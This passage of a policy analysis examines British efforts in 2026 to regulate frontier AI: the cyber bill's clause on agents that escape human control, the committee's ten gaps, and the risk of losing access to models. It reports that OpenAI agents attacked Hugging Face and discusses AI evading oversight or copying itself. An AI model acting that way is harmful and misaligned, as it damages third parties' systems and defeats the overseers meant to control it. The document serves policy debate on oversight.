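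The commitments she asked about were mostly promises to let governments test models and to publish safety plans. OpenAI could have kept them all without telling Britain about the break-in. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account of the statement does not name their countries.

Pre-deployment testing would not have filled the gap either. AISI had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found it increasingly able to sustain long hacking operations, a result OpenAI cited in its first account of the incident. But the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so OpenAI had no reason to show it to AISI under an arrangement to test models before release.

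## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and AI agents

When Dame Chi Onwurah asked in September 2026 whether the government was considering new statutory requirements for AI, peers were already trying to add some to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, because there was no AI bill to amend. The bill, which had reached the House of Lords in June, updates rules from 2018 on how providers of essential services, such as energy, water and health care, protect their computer systems and report attacks on them.

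### Lord Clement-Jones's amendment

In late August Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had worried about sandboxes in the spring, proposed a clause giving AISI the legal powers it lacked. The clause, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have let AISI set safety standards for certain frontier AI systems and inspect both the systems and their developers' practices. If a system fell short, AISI could have required changes or suspended it. Ministers would have decided later which systems the clause covered, based on the computing power used in training, the system's abilities or anything else they thought appropriate. The Tony Blair Institute had suggested a similar division of labour in 2024.

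The clause shared a flaw with American chemicals law. AISI could have used its powers only where a system's capabilities posed "a material risk" to the computer systems behind essential services. A reluctant developer could have told AISI to prove that risk before inspecting a model, even though inspection is one of the best ways to find out whether the risk exists. AISI would have been better placed than the EPA was, because it can gather evidence by testing any model on sale, but it would have struggled with unreleased models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The clause also let AISI inspect only to check whether a system met its standards, so somebody would have had to write the standards first, which brings back premise 1 of the study-first argument.

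Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, went further and wanted AISI to assess and approve some AI products before anyone could offer them in Britain. Their makers would first have had to show that the products could not cross "red lines" such as evading human oversight or copying themselves. Proving that a model cannot do something is much harder than reporting what it did in a test. Another proposal, from Clement-Jones, Kidron and the Conservative Baroness Harding, would have let ministers shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Operators would then have had to report on the incident before restarting.

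In the Lords Grand Committee at the start of September, Baroness Lloyd resisted bringing AI developers into the bill, consistent with the point-of-use approach she had defended in June. Clement-Jones's clause failed because a Grand Committee does not vote and so cannot add a clause that the government opposes.

### A smaller request, refused in February

Ministers had already rejected a much more modest proposal. In February Iqbal Mohamed, an MP, proposed requiring organisations that report a cyber incident to give details of any machine-learning system involved. When deciding whether an incident was serious enough to report, they would also have had to consider whether such a system had failed in a way that was new to their sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. The national cyber incident team would then have had 72 hours to share the technical information with AISI.

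This is close to a pure information-forcing rule, since it would not have restricted any AI system. It would have added a few lines to reports that organisations already had to write, and might have led them to report some incidents they would otherwise have left out. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records the short debate. Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman who introduced the amendments on Mohamed's behalf, said "We do not know what we do not know" and took their purpose to be building a dataset on AI's role in cyber incidents.

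Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic". It did not name any other source of risk for organisations to report on, and he thought naming AI would give it undue priority. He added that the government was dealing with AI risks mainly at the point of use, and also through AISI. Spencer withdrew the amendment.

Narayan's argument works better for security duties than for reports. A hospital should protect its records from every kind of attack, and a law focused on AI might distract it from other threats. But a reporting form can include a question about AI without implying that AI matters most, just as police can record the weather at a car crash. A better objection would have been that victims often cannot answer such a question. In July, Hugging Face knew that it was under attack, but not whose model was responsible.

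*UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that when the Lords first debated the bill on 14 July, parliamentarians complained that it had an "AI-shaped hole in it". The government was willing to broaden reporting, but not because of AI. Under Lloyd's own amendments, organisations would have to consider whether an attack had compromised any data relating to their service, whereas the bill had mentioned only data about the service's users.

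### A power to ban without a power to inspect

Lloyd also proposed a power over suppliers, which appears in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. Ministers could order an essential service to remove or stop using another company's product if they thought its use could threaten national security, whether or not the supplier was British. At about the same time, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

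The amendment does not mention AI, but its wording, "goods, services or facilities", is broad enough to include a model. A minister could therefore order an electricity company to stop using an American model without gaining any right to inspect it. Supporters of information-forcing regulation would give ministers the power to demand information before the power to ban, because justifying a ban takes more knowledge than asking a question.

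The power might still lead developers to disclose some information. Ministers would normally have to consult the supplier before giving an order, and a developer about to lose every electricity company in Britain as a customer would have a strong reason to show what it knew. This is roughly how a penalty default works. But ministers could skip the consultation on grounds of national security, and they would already need some reason to suspect the product.

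### The October clause

On 12 October Narayan, by then minister of state for AI, changed the government's position. In the written statement announcing that AISI had kept its access to new models, he said the government was considering how the bill could help people understand and guard against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". He mentioned identifying and reporting near misses, investigating AI incidents properly and sharing the lessons. The government was also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He said it was revisiting the bill because of the speed of AI's progress. The Hugging Face break-in was presumably another reason.

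The government tabled its clause a week later, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. It concerns compromises of computer systems that may have been caused by people losing oversight or control of an AI agent. The word "may" is useful because a reasonable suspicion about the cause should be enough to start asking questions. In California, officials had to decide whether the July break-in demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe before they could say that OpenAI owed them a report.

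The clause allows ministers to write regulations but does not itself impose any duties. The government plans to use the regulations to set security requirements and make organisations notify those affected by an incident and preserve the evidence. Government experts could review incidents, backed by inspections and penalties. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the stated aim is to learn how AI incidents occur and stop them from happening again, and that the government will consult industry on the regulations.

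The duty to preserve evidence may be the most valuable of these. METR could work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI still had records of the agents' actions and reasoning. If an organisation routinely deletes its agents' logs after a few weeks, experts who arrive in the second month will not learn much.

The clause covers near misses less well, though Narayan had mentioned them on 12 October. It starts from a compromised system, so it seems to leave out an agent that escapes its controls but is stopped before it does any damage. But the bill's general definition of an incident includes events "capable of having" a harmful effect, which may cover some of these cases.

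Harding had proposed a fuller duty, under which organisations covered by the bill would have had 72 hours to report near misses, smaller incidents and cyber threats. Reporting would not in itself have exposed them to extra liability. But she defined a cyber threat as any potential event that could harm a computer system or its users. Read literally, that covers almost every unpatched flaw in the country, and regulators would have received more reports than they could handle. A duty limited to near misses involving AI agents would have been much easier to manage.

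### Whom the clause reaches

In a factsheet published in November, the government says the clause is not a general framework for AI and does not cover the developers of underlying models merely because they built them. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. She argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their models and punish those that refuse.

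Smith's argument depends on the bill's category of "critical supplier". Regulators can designate a company as a critical supplier if essential services rely on it, and the company then has duties of its own. She writes that if an energy company uses an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its computer network, and the agent starts giving strangers access to patients' records. The new duties would most obviously fall on the hospital, because it provides an essential service. It would have to keep the logs, tell the patients and give the experts access. If an American developer runs the agent for the hospital as a paid service, a regulator might designate that developer too. If the hospital's own staff built the agent on a model they had downloaded, the model's developer may not know that the hospital exists, and it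 is hard to see how it could count as the hospital's supplier.

The word "merely" in the government's assurance still allows for the first kind of developer, so the two readings conflict less than they seem to. The government is describing how it intends to use the power, while Smith is describing how far a minister might stretch it. She has a point, because a factsheet does not bind a later government. The bill also does not seem to limit critical suppliers to a small group. Lord Ravensdale, another peer, proposed barring regulators from designating a company solely because it served one essential provider, which would have been unnecessary if the bill already ruled that out.

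But the power is narrower than Smith's summary suggests. A regulator has to choose to designate a supplier, and the clause covers incidents in which an agent may have got out of control. It would be a poor basis for inspecting a developer whose models had not been involved in such an incident. A British penalty would also be hard to collect from a company with no business in Britain.

Smith also fears that more regulation will delay access to new models in Britain, which depends on foreign ones because it has no general-purpose developer of its own. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The gap between Britain and the EU suggests that regulation may cause some releases to be delayed or withheld. But Britain had no law on frontier AI, so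 something else must explain the delays there. A duty that applies after an incident also gives a developer little reason to hold back a launch.

Her complaint about scrutiny is harder to answer. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when the Lords could make substantial changes, and peers agreed to it seven days later. Clement-Jones had earlier proposed that ministers should normally have to consult the public for at least eight weeks before making some of the bill's other regulations. A similar requirement would be sensible here, because the regulations will contain most of what matters about this power.

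### How much the government conceded

In February the government would not add a question about AI to a form, but by October it wanted a legal power to make organisations keep evidence about AI agents and to have its own experts examine that evidence. This is a concession to the information-forcing reply, because the government now accepts that it may not learn enough from these incidents if it relies on people to volunteer information. It was also prepared to take the power before working out the detailed rules, although Sunak had treated that kind of uncertainty as a reason to wait.

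The concession applies only after an incident. AISI still cannot require a developer to provide a model before release or hand over its internal test results. For some dangers, information that arrives after an incident is much too late. If a model can help build a biological weapon, the government needs to know before there is an attack. A minister could support the October clause and still accept premise 3, that developers will voluntarily tell the government what it needs to know, for the period before a model goes on sale.

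Even after an incident, the clause may send the experts to the wrong organisation. They could learn what the hospital's agent did from the hospital's logs. To find out why, they might need to run the model without its safeguards or search its training data, and only the developer can provide those. If the agent had broken in from outside, as OpenAI's did, the hospital would have even less evidence to give them. The government would learn far more from regulations that covered the developer in such cases, so supporters of information-forcing rules have some reason to hope that Smith is right about the clause's scope. Three weeks after the Lords agreed to the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

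The clause is also some way from taking effect. The bill began in the Commons, according to the official record of its progress, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, so MPs must consider the Lords' changes before it can receive royal assent and become law. That does not appear to have happened by early December 2026. Ministers must then consult on the regulations and write them. Even before the clause was added, the government's proposed timetable for implementing the bill ran into 2029, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which feared that Andy Burnham's reorganisation of Whitehall would cause further delay.

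## The November 2026 call for statutory access and the fear of losing it

The clause on AI agents lets the government investigate after an agent may have got out of control. On 18 November 2026, a little over three weeks after the Lords agreed to the clause, a committee of MPs asked for powers that would apply before anything went wrong. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a central part of this request on 6 December. He warned that Britain might lose access to the best models if it passed a law, but did not claim that frontier AI was too poorly understood to regulate.

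### The committee's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth* is the most complete official British statement of the information-forcing reply, though its recommendations go well beyond information. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but wrote that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when a public assessment of a model's safety differs from their own. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party.

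All of this had already gone wrong in 2026: AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, the public did not learn until August what OpenAI's agents had been doing in May, and Anthropic released Fable 5 despite the weaknesses AISI had found. Unlike the other two cases, the Fable 5 release did not involve a lack of information.

The committee made recommendations on ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Some of the recommendations would help the government get information, and others would let it tell developers what to do.

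| Gap | Mostly serves |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Control |
| Statutory powers for model access | Learning |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Learning |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Control |
| Evidence of safety before release | Both |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Learning |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Control |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Control |
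| Liability and redress | Control |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Learning |

Requiring evidence before release serves both purposes, and the balance between them depends on what the law accepts as evidence. A rule that only makes developers file the results they have resembles Europe's REACH regulation for chemicals, while a rule that makes them prove the model is safe amounts to licensing. The committee's phrase "safety-proof evidence" suggests something closer to licensing.

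Some of the measures would also work against each other. Stronger liability gives companies a reason to keep incidents quiet because it raises *c*, the cost of disclosure in the formula for when a developer reports a fault. Protecting whistleblowers has the opposite effect because it raises *p*, the chance that someone finds out. A bill with all ten measures would need to specify how far a company's own incident report could count against it in court.

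The committee put definitions of acceptable harm at the top of its list, although these require the most understanding. None of the four learning measures depends on them. If Parliament waited for the definitions before passing the rest, it would repeat the mistake of American chemicals law by requiring knowledge before granting the means to get it. The committee also made a reasonable request for a government strategy on how existing and new laws would fit together, but Labour's promised bill of 2024 had stalled while ministers worked on something more comprehensive.

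The committee argued for these powers mainly as a way to build trust, rather than as a way to learn. It said Britain will gain from AI only if people trust it enough to use it, and cited estimates that the technology could add up to £38 billion a year to economic output. This answers premise 4 of the study-first argument, that legislating early does more harm than waiting. The answer is plausible, but a hospital choosing scheduling software may not care much whether AISI has a legal right to test the underlying model.

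### What former employees could tell MPs

The committee began taking evidence for its inquiry on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described leaving over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs put this evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how those companies worked with AISI. AISI and senior officials appeared last. Byrne said afterwards that whistleblowers had warned of "catastrophic risks that lie ahead".

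MPs therefore learned something from insiders without a new law, much as the FDA did from tobacco employees in the 1990s. But former employees can describe only what they saw before they left, and the companies can dispute it. The MPs could compare the two accounts in one sitting but could not check either against the companies' files. This is a good argument for independent verification, whichever side was right.

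A British whistleblower law could protect staff at Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, much more easily than an engineer at OpenAI in California.

### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November Andy Burnham told MPs that he had received a letter from AISI the day before. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the transcript. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham said he wanted to start a new conversation about AI, and set out four principles for it:

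- people should be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene
- developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly
- independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- AI should serve good purposes, with the most powerful models kept from people who would misuse them

The middle two principles cover much of what the committee wanted for learning. They also show that AISI's findings reached a prime minister and apparently changed what he said, which is how Rishi Sunak meant the arrangement to work.

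Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted so much of METR's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some in the industry thought intervention was needed. But he presented the principles as a step towards global guardrails, to be discussed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and did not say that Parliament would require anyone to follow them.

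### Reynolds's answer

Six days later the BBC asked Reynolds about legislation. According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), he opposed a law requiring independent testing of frontier models before release and thought it would be counter-productive. He said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and then "lost access to the frontier models". He thought no country could pass such a law on its own.

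Reynolds also doubted that a law would achieve much, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). His reason was that most frontier development happens in the United States and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

These claims are compatible if the law applies to American developers only through their sales in Britain. A developer that stopped selling here would escape the law, leaving Britain with what Reynolds called rules with no one to regulate. Without that condition, the claims seem to conflict, because a law too weak to affect American developers would hardly drive them away.

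Officials also feared that creating a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about Parliament's power, but Reynolds was questioning whether it would be wise to use it.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a defence think tank, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators and for the cybersecurity specialists who use models to defend computer systems. Ordinary customers are a fourth group. A developer could cut off one group and keep serving the others, and the harm to the developer would vary greatly depending on the group.

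Reynolds was also answering a demand for compulsory testing before release. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a duty to hand over existing test results would burden a developer much less, so a threat to leave over them would be less credible.

### What leaving Britain would cost a developer

A threat is credible if the person making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. Suppose a model earns its developer a yearly profit *v* in Britain. Complying with a British law costs *k* a year. It also costs *r*, because other governments may copy the law once a company has accepted it. The developer withdraws the model if

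*k* + *r* > *v*

In an invented example, *v* is £200 million, *k* is £10 million and *r* is £50 million, so the developer stays. It would withdraw a specialised model that earns only £5 million in Britain. If a company left, its customers would move to its rivals, so each developer has a reason to stay if the others leave.

Britain can influence *k* and *r*. If it asks for the documents that developers already prepare for California and the European Commission, *k* is small and so is *r*, because the precedent exists. Compulsory independent testing before every release would be newer and more intrusive, and a developer might resist it in Britain to discourage larger countries from trying it.

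The European Union provides some evidence on this. Although it can inspect and fine OpenAI and Anthropic, both answered its questions in autumn 2026 rather than leave. But Europe is a much bigger market, so *v* is larger there.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for third-party evaluators. It would also be awkward, then, for Anthropic to abandon a country for requiring them. It would be less awkward for Meta, whose Nick Clegg complained in 2024 about jumping through hoops in every country.

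A developer can also launch in Britain later than elsewhere, which seems a more realistic danger than outright withdrawal. Such a delay would be a security risk as well as an inconvenience. Smith gives the example of researchers who used OpenAI's tools to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think 70% of websites use. If British defenders got such tools a month late, they would be exposed for that month to attackers who already had them.

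Reynolds's argument therefore does not depend on withdrawal being likely, because even a small chance of losing such tools could be serious. But the size of the risk depends on the law's terms. Parliament could let a model go on sale after a set deadline, even if AISI has not finished testing it. That deadline would have to be much shorter than the 90 days that American officials get to review a new chemical.

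### How often regulation has delayed models

The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study that Smith cites. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in Britain and the EU with availability in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

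Over eight years, developers delayed or withheld about 26 models in Britain, or 7%, and about 41 in the EU, or 11%. Meta delayed or withheld the most, about 15% of its releases in Britain and 26% in the EU. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest on a widely used index of capabilities. This fits the formula, since a developer gives up the most by withholding its best product, though only a few models have ever held the top rank.

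Reynolds's fear has some basis, because the researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases they found across the two markets. The main cause was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data, so Britain could have delays without any law on frontier AI. The study also relies on companies' public statements and actions, and companies that dislike a law have a reason to blame it for their delays.

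Data protection law restricts what developers may do with people's information, so complying can mean changing the model. Handing over test results doesn't require such changes, so the GovAI figures probably overstate the delay from a disclosure law. They are less reassuring about compulsory testing before release, which could delay a launch by design.

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* that the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed releases. Figueiredo adds that their data ended before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and that they cautioned that enforcement might create barriers later. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wanted policymakers to be "calibrated to the risk" of delays, Euronews (2026) reported.

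Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI's researchers attribute this to tougher enforcement and to regulators taking longer to explain how the rules applied to language models. A British information duty would therefore cause fewer delays if officials said early what they wanted. This is hard to reconcile with the case for a broad duty that officials make more precise as they learn.

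### Access lost without a British law

In June 2026 Britain lost access to two leading models for reasons unrelated to British regulation. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Both returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). GovAI's researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

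The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reached a similar view in July, saying the restrictions showed that even allies could cut Britain off, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). That month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice that developers had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases. Kelly noted that the September request to keep models from AISI came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House body. An American official explained that "they're American companies".

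Declining to legislate did not protect Britain from any of this. If Britain can lose access for reasons unrelated to its own laws, Reynolds cannot treat voluntary arrangements as the safe choice.

But the same events support a better version of his argument, because the US government could make a more credible threat than any developer could alone. Leaving Britain would cost OpenAI money, whereas the US government would lose very little by forcing the company out. If Washington objected to a British law on American companies, it could retaliate with tools it had already used.

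Whether Washington would object depends partly on what Britain asked for. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times, so Washington would have little reason to object if Britain required the same. A British demand to test unreleased American models would be more sensitive, because American officials had wanted to see those models first.

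### AISI's weaker position

Developers would give up much less by shutting out AISI than by leaving the British market. They would lose free expert testing, and they could no longer point to AISI's work as evidence of their caution. They can still learn useful things from AISI's tests, such as its recent finding that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. But American developers can get some similar testing at home, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The officials' fear that AISI will lose access is therefore more convincing than the fear that developers will stop selling to British customers.

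A law would also replace some of the access that AISI might lose. If developers had to let AISI test any model they sold in Britain, they could not retaliate by refusing those tests. They could still withhold whatever the law left out, such as unreleased prototypes, early safeguards and frank conversations with engineers. Some of AISI's most useful access has been of this kind.

Reynolds weakened the government's bargaining position by saying this in public. Viscount Camrose had treated a company's refusal to cooperate as a reason to regulate, whereas Reynolds treated the possibility of refusal as a reason not to. A company that wants to avoid a law now has a reason to hint that it might stop cooperating.

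### Powers in reserve

Parliament could pass a reserve power to compel access, which ministers could activate only if voluntary access failed. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". With a reserve power, ministers could act through regulations instead of a new bill, so companies would have to take that vague warning seriously.

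Suppose voluntary cooperation would impose a burden of 2 on a developer and compulsory access a burden of 10 (again, the numbers are invented). If refusing raises the chance of compulsion by 10 percentage points, it adds an expected burden of 1, which is less than the burden of cooperating, so the developer refuses. If refusing raises the chance by 30 points, the expected burden is 3, and the developer cooperates.

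A reserve power would work only if its trigger were clear. AISI could report to Parliament how many models it had requested, how many it had received and how much time it had to test each one. That would reveal outright refusals but not partial ones. Ministers would also need to distinguish a developer acting on its own from one following a request from Washington, because a British threat might not sway the latter. Even with a clear trigger, ministers might never use the power if they fear the consequences of using it as much as Reynolds fears those of passing it.

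### Duties that apply only to sale

Byrne's approach would attach conditions to selling AI in Britain. Parliament could, for example, require a developer to file its existing test results by the day it launches a model here. If the developer did not need officials to approve the file first, it would have little reason to delay the launch.

Conditions on sale would not cover research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, and would do little about models that companies offer only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. GovAI's researchers found several such releases in early 2026. A developer loses very little by leaving British organisations off such a list, so Britain has the least bargaining power over some of the models it most needs to understand.

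Free models would also be hard to cover. The committee worried that cheap, downloadable Chinese models could become common across the British economy. Their developers may have no British sales to lose, and AISI can already test the models without permission. But AISI cannot get the developers' own records, and conditions on sale would not change that.

### Acting with other countries

Joint action would make withdrawal more expensive, because a developer would have to give up several markets at once. The idea has a good deal of support. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The committee was already collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention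 on AI safety.

This course is the most consistent with Reynolds's objection to acting alone, but it is slow. The G20 includes the United States and China, and an agreement that needed both would probably be vague or take a long time to negotiate. Governments can pass domestic laws without waiting for such an agreement, as California did without the rest of the United States and the EU did without a global convention.

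Britain could start by asking developers only for the safety frameworks and model reports that most of them already send to the Commission. This would add little work, and no company could say that Britain was setting a precedent. Britain would still have to keep the documents as secure as the Commission does, because a leak of an American developer's records might reduce Britain's access more than the law itself would.
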